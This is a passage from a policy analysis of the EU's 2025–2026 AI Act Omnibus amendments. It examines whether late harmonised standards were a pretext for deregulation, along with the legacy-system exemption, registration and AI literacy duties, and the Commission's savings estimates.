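The exemption does not free older systems from the Act's bans on certain practices or from other laws, such as those on discrimination and data protection. Recruitment software also changes often, and replacing the model that ranks candidates may well bring a tool under the high-risk rules. But it is unclear how large a change has to be to end the exemption. Article 111(2) refers to "significant changes", while recital 39 says the exemption lasts as long as the design "remains unchanged", which sounds stricter. The article takes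 precedence over the recital, so minor updates should be safe. This gives providers a reason to keep updates minor, even when a larger one would improve the system.

The main exception is for high-risk systems intended for public authorities. Their providers and users must take the necessary steps to comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design never changes. If the company in the example had built its tool for city councils, the exemption would last less than three years.

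Spain wanted to apply the 2030 deadline to every older high-risk system. It argued in its comments to the Council of the European Union that the exemption leaves such systems "devoid of effective regulatory oversight". The change would have made a potentially permanent exemption temporary while still giving companies extra time. Spain called it highly desirable but not a red line, and lawmakers did not adopt it. Austria's plan would also have limited the problem. It would have applied the requirements from August 2026 and the penalties later, so a tool launched in November 2027 would have been too late for the exemption.

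### Two other laws with late standards

The EU had faced this problem before with cybersecurity rules for radio equipment, which cover internet-connected products such as phones, smart watches and baby monitors. The rules were due to apply from 1 August 2024, but the standards were late, so the Commission postponed the rules to 1 August 2025. The new date was also fixed and did not depend on the standards. The references to the main standards, the EN 18031 series, appeared in the Official Journal in January 2025, with some restrictions. Manufacturers had about six months to use them before the rules took effect.

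The radio equipment case shows that a single fixed postponement can be enough, but the legal argument for delay was stronger there than for most AI systems. A radio equipment manufacturer that cannot rely on harmonised standards for the postponed requirements has to go to a notified body, so the missing standards could have forced a whole market to use outside assessors at once. Under the AI Act's Annex III, only biometric providers were in that position.

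The Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for software and connected devices, is a closer match. Most manufacturers can assess their own products whether or not standards exist. But makers of some more sensitive products, such as password managers, generally need an outside assessment unless they apply harmonised standards or a recognised alternative. The first supporting standard came only on 18 November 2026.

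The Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, set 11 December 2027 as the start of its main obligations and 11 September 2026 as the start of some reporting duties. Lawmakers did not tie either date to the standards. If the main date holds, manufacturers will have had the first standard for just under thirteen months when the obligations begin, and any later standards for less time. The obligations would begin nine days after the AI Act's rules for Annex III systems, so a company that sells recruitment software could have to start complying with both laws in the same month, with some of the standards for each still missing.

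## Whether the standards gap was a pretext for wider changes

In November 2025 the Commission proposed 33 numbered amendments to the AI Act, only one of which postponed the high-risk rules. Some of the others were editorial, but several would have removed or weakened duties unrelated to standards. Critics took these as a sign that the late standards were an excuse for wider changes.

Leufer (2025), an analyst at the campaign group Access Now, used the word "pretext" in *Digital Rights Are on the Chopping Block in the European Commission's Omnibus*, written on the day the Commission published its proposal. Leufer wrote that the Commission wanted the delay "supposedly" because the standards were late. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, called the process "a vehicle for deregulation" in *AI Omnibus deal*, written after negotiators agreed on the final text in May 2026.

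Consumer groups and trade unions had objected before there was a proposal. In EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), the consumer organisation BEUC, Amnesty International, Corporate Europe Observatory, the public service union EPSU and others opposed any delay. They cited a Financial Times report in which EU lawmakers warned against "dangerous" moves to water down the AI rules. They also said industry was mainly responsible for the late standards it was complaining about. They cited research on industry's influence over the drafting, but gave no evidence that companies had deliberately delayed the work.

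Critics often treat three separate claims as one. The first is that the missing standards did not require a delay, which is true for most providers of Annex III systems but not for providers of biometric ones. The second is that the Commission used an urgent change of dates to advance unrelated amendments. The third, and most serious, is that the Commission used the missing standards to hide a wish to deregulate. Even if the second claim is true, it does not prove the third, because the Commission could have attached unrelated amendments to a delay it sincerely thought necessary.

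### Changes the late standards do not explain

The standards gap explains the new dates, and delays in designating notified bodies explain the amendments meant to get those bodies working sooner. The Commission also wanted to give generative AI systems already on sale six more months to mark their output as artificial, because companies had said adding marking to existing systems was difficult and costly.

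The plan to move supervision of many AI systems from national authorities to the Commission's AI Office is harder to classify as either a response to the late start or a wider change. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied the proposal, reported that many governments wanted the move because they lacked money and specialist staff. It would therefore have eased one cause of the late start. But the transfer was permanent, and Parliament had already asked for more central supervision when it negotiated the original Act.

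Neither late standards nor late authorities explain four other proposals. The first concerned AI literacy. Since February 2025, Article 4 had required companies that develop or use AI to make sure their staff understood it well enough. The Commission wanted to replace this with a duty on itself and national governments to encourage companies to train their staff. It argued that a uniform obligation didn't work and that companies didn't know what a "sufficient" level of literacy was. The complaint is reasonable, but the missing standards don't explain the change, because they concerned high-risk systems and the literacy duty covered all AI systems.

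The Commission also wanted to stop requiring providers to register some systems used in high-risk areas. Under Article 6(3), a provider may decide that such a system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task, and so avoid the high-risk rules. Article 49(2) required the provider to record this decision in a public database. The Commission called the requirement disproportionate because the systems were not high-risk. But this reasoning depends on providers classifying their systems correctly, which the database would let others check.

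The expected saving from dropping the registration requirement was tiny. Commission officials estimated that registration would take two and a half hours and cost €100 per company, for at most 1,485 companies. In Access Now's *A call to EU legislators*, BEUC, Corporate Europe Observatory, several unions and Laura Caroli, the former parliamentary adviser, argued that without it authorities would not know how many companies had exempted themselves. Leufer thought dropping registration was far worse than the delay, and noted that the Commission had left it out of its press release.

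The remaining two proposals were less one-sided. Companies that had outgrown the definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise would get some of the privileges of smaller firms, including simpler documentation and special consideration when authorities set fines. Late standards raise costs for these companies too, but the privileges would continue after the standards arrived. The Commission also wanted to let all providers and users of AI process sensitive data, such as data about ethnicity or health, to detect and correct bias. The Act had allowed this only for providers of high-risk systems. The change could help companies find discrimination, but EDRi warned that it could make the use of such data routine.

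The critics are therefore right that the Commission bundled the delay with changes that had little or nothing to do with standards. But the Commission didn't claim that late standards justified all of these changes. In the second recital of its proposal, it said consultations had shown a separate need for measures to make compliance easier.

### The data protection authorities' opinion

The EU's data protection authorities judged the delay and the other amendments separately. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, adopted Joint Opinion 1/2026 on 20 January 2026 (Pingen, 2026, *EDPB and EDPS Warn Against Weakening AI Act Safeguards*). In the text published by ANSPDCP, Romania's data protection authority, they accepted that some of the reasons for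 the delay might be "at least partially objective", but worried about the delay's effect on fundamental rights while AI was changing so quickly.

The EDPB and EDPS (2026) asked lawmakers to consider keeping the original date for some duties, such as transparency. They opposed ending registration, saying this would encourage providers to claim undeserved exemptions, and wanted the AI literacy duty on companies to remain. They also wanted to limit the new permission to use sensitive data to cases where bias could do sufficiently serious harm. They supported the general aim of simplification, so their objections are harder to dismiss as opposition to any change.

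### What lawmakers kept, softened and added

Parliament and the Council restored part of what the Commission had wanted to remove.

| Commission proposal | Problem it addressed | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Later dates for high-risk rules | Late standards and authorities | Kept, with fixed dates |
| Codes and a transitional period for notified bodies | Late designation | Kept |
| No AI literacy duty for companies | Unclear duty and its cost | Softer duty for companies |
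| No registration of exempted systems | Administrative cost | Registration kept, with less information |
| Privileges for mid-sized firms | Compliance cost | Kept, including a simplified documentation form |
| Wider use of sensitive data to detect bias | Discrimination by other AI systems | Kept, with stricter wording |

Under recital 8 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), companies must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of it. The Commission had written in its recitals that processing sensitive data should be possible "where necessary". Lawmakers changed this to "exceptionally and where strictly necessary" and kept the safeguards that already applied to high-risk systems.

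Registration survived in a weaker form. In an open letter sent before the final negotiations, EDRi (2026) and about 40 other groups noted that both Parliament and the Council wanted to restore it. But both would have let providers leave out the countries where they sold the system and their reason for claiming the exemption. Without the reason, it is much harder for outsiders to challenge a doubtful claim. EDRi confirmed that the final deal requires less information than the original Act. The database is also late. Henning (2026) reports in *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards* that the Commission will not set it up until the second half of 2027.

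*AI Omnibus*, by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), describes the result as "harmful deregulation" but says that many of the worst proposals failed. ECNL, which had campaigned against ending registration, considered keeping it the most important success.

Some of the most significant changes were not in the Commission's proposal. Lawmakers added a new definition of "safety component" that is narrower as well as clearer. A system meant only for convenience, user assistance or better performance does not have a safety function under recital 7, and the provider determines what the system is meant for. The Commission had planned to clarify the concept of a safety component in guidelines.

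Lawmakers also moved machinery to its own sector's rules. The Commission had planned only guidelines on how the AI Act and machinery law fit together. EDRi objects that machinery law deals with physical safety, while AI in a factory can also set the pace of work and monitor employees. Parliament had wanted to change the treatment of regulated products more broadly, and EDRi and its co-signatories warned that this would weaken protection in medical AI. The final law lets the Commission limit particular AI Act requirements where product law already gives equivalent protection.

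Other additions made the Act stricter. Lawmakers banned AI systems that generate or manipulate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider may not sell a system intended to produce such material, or one that lacks reasonable safeguards and can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it. EDRi accepted that the harms were severe but objected that lawmakers had added the bans late, although the Act already had a procedure for reviewing prohibited practices.

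The Commission did not propose the new safety definition or the transfer of machinery, so it could not have been using the standards gap as a pretext for them. But both changes support the critics' warning about reopening the Act, because once it was open for amendment, lawmakers could reduce the number of systems it covered as well as postpone its high-risk rules.

### Evidence of a deregulatory motive

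The order of events makes it unlikely that the Commission invented the standards problem. CEN and CENELEC had reported significant delays in September 2024, five months before the Commission announced its simplification programme on 11 February 2025. In early June 2025 Poland, which then chaired the Council, suggested delaying the rules, according to a Euractiv report cited in EDRi's joint letter. The two bodies had by then missed their first deadline. Parts of industry were also calling for a delay by July, and the Commission proposed one in November, after the second deadline had passed.

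The Commission was already looking for ways to reduce the burden of EU law before CEN and CENELEC missed any deadline. National leaders encouraged it in March, June and October 2025, and in October they specifically called for simplification "on digital". The Commission would probably have proposed some changes to the AI Act even if the standards had been on time.

The Commission openly stated its intention to cut costs. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus* (2025), a presentation to governments two days after the proposal, described the wider digital package as the seventh in a series meant to support competitiveness. Officials expected the package to save businesses €5 billion by 2029. A Commission official told reporters that "simplification is not deregulation", according to Cyprus Mail's *EU to delay high risk AI rules until 2027* (2025). Critics can reasonably dispute that description.

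Critics also point to lobbying. *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026), by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, traces the influence of large technology companies on the package. Liberties, a civil liberties network, argued that the package served the demands of industry and the US government. The Commission's consultation figures give these criticisms some support. Companies and business associations sent 63% of the responses to its autumn 2025 call for evidence, while NGOs, trade unions and consumer organisations together sent 13%.

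Some companies clearly hoped for more than extra time. The industry association DIGITALEUROPE subtitled its February 2026 position paper, *AI omnibus*, "a necessary pause to enable real simplification". It said in the paper that the standards would not be ready and that the debate should go beyond timelines. The association evidently saw the delay as a chance to change the rules, but its complaint about the standards could still be true.

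### The missing impact assessment

The Commission normally prepares an impact assessment for a major proposal, comparing the costs and benefits of different options. It called the Omnibus amendments technical and published only the staff working document for them. EDRi and its co-signatories said this broke the Commission's own commitments on good lawmaking.

The Commission's claim that it had no options to compare is unconvincing. Lawmakers found intermediate options, a softer AI literacy duty and a shorter registration entry, which the Commission could have compared with its own proposals. The Commission also relied partly on its 2021 impact assessment for the original Act, but that assessment did not cover the literacy duty or the Article 6(3) exemption, which Parliament and the Council added later.

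Urgency is a better excuse, but only for the postponement, which had to take effect before August 2026. The Commission could have proposed it separately and taken longer over the changes on AI literacy, registration and sensitive data.

Commission staff considered what a delay would mean for fundamental rights and judged the delay proportionate because applying the rules on time might be impossible in practice or extremely costly. They did not estimate how many people would go without protection or what harm might result. In the same document, they acknowledged that standards were voluntary and that companies could comply without them.

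### Where the savings came from

The Commission estimated that the Omnibus would save €297.2 to €433.2 million a year. Its staff working document breaks this down:

| Change | Estimated yearly saving | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Ending companies' AI literacy duty | €222.75 million | 51–75% |
| Postponing the high-risk rules | €68–204 million | 23–47% |
| Moving supervision to the AI Office | €3.7 million | About 1% |
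| Privileges for mid-sized firms | €2.5 million | Under 1% |
| Ending registration of exempted systems | €148,500 | Under 0.1% |

More than half of the expected saving came from changing the AI literacy duty, a change the late standards do not explain. This is strong evidence that cutting costs was an aim in its own right. However, the estimate is weak because the Commission assumed an average cost of €1,000 for each of roughly 222,750 companies that use AI. Much of the saving may also never appear, since the final law keeps a softer version of the duty.

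To estimate the saving from postponement, the Commission assumed that compliance would cost 34% more without standards. The figure came from a survey of companies that had pledged to apply parts of the Act early. Only 44 responded, and the published percentages are consistent with either 15 or 30 answers to this question. The 34% average seems to include the 40% who gave no estimate as if they expected no increase. Leaving them out would raise the average to about 57%. But the Commission applied the 34% to its maximum estimate of compliance costs from 2021, so its estimate of the saving could be too high or too low.

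The Jacques Delors Centre paper *The EU’s Digital and AI Omnibus* calls the savings estimates for the wider package "overly simplistic and one-sided". The think tank argues that other effects, such as new legal uncertainty, could outweigh the savings.

### The opposite criticism

The Commission mainly defended its proposal by saying that it had not changed which AI systems the Act regulated or the substantive requirements for them. That was broadly accurate, although the Commission also wanted to remove the AI literacy and registration duties. It is less accurate for the final law, because lawmakers narrowed the safety definition and changed how the Act covers machinery.

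Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much, complained in September 2026 that the changes were "more cosmetic than real". Whether or not the demands are excessive, that description is fair for a company selling a recruitment tool, which will have to meet largely the same requirements, only later. EDRi's account of a weaker law is more accurate for machinery makers.

The Commission may revisit the requirements before they apply. Alongside the Omnibus it launched a Digital Fitness Check, a review of EU digital law meant to identify further changes for the second half of its 2024–2029 mandate. That period begins around mid-2027, a few months before the rules for Annex III systems are due to start. EDRi fears that companies will treat implementation as "a second chance to weaken rules they dislike". If the Commission proposes weaker requirements after the standards are finished, it will no longer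 be able to cite late standards as a justification.
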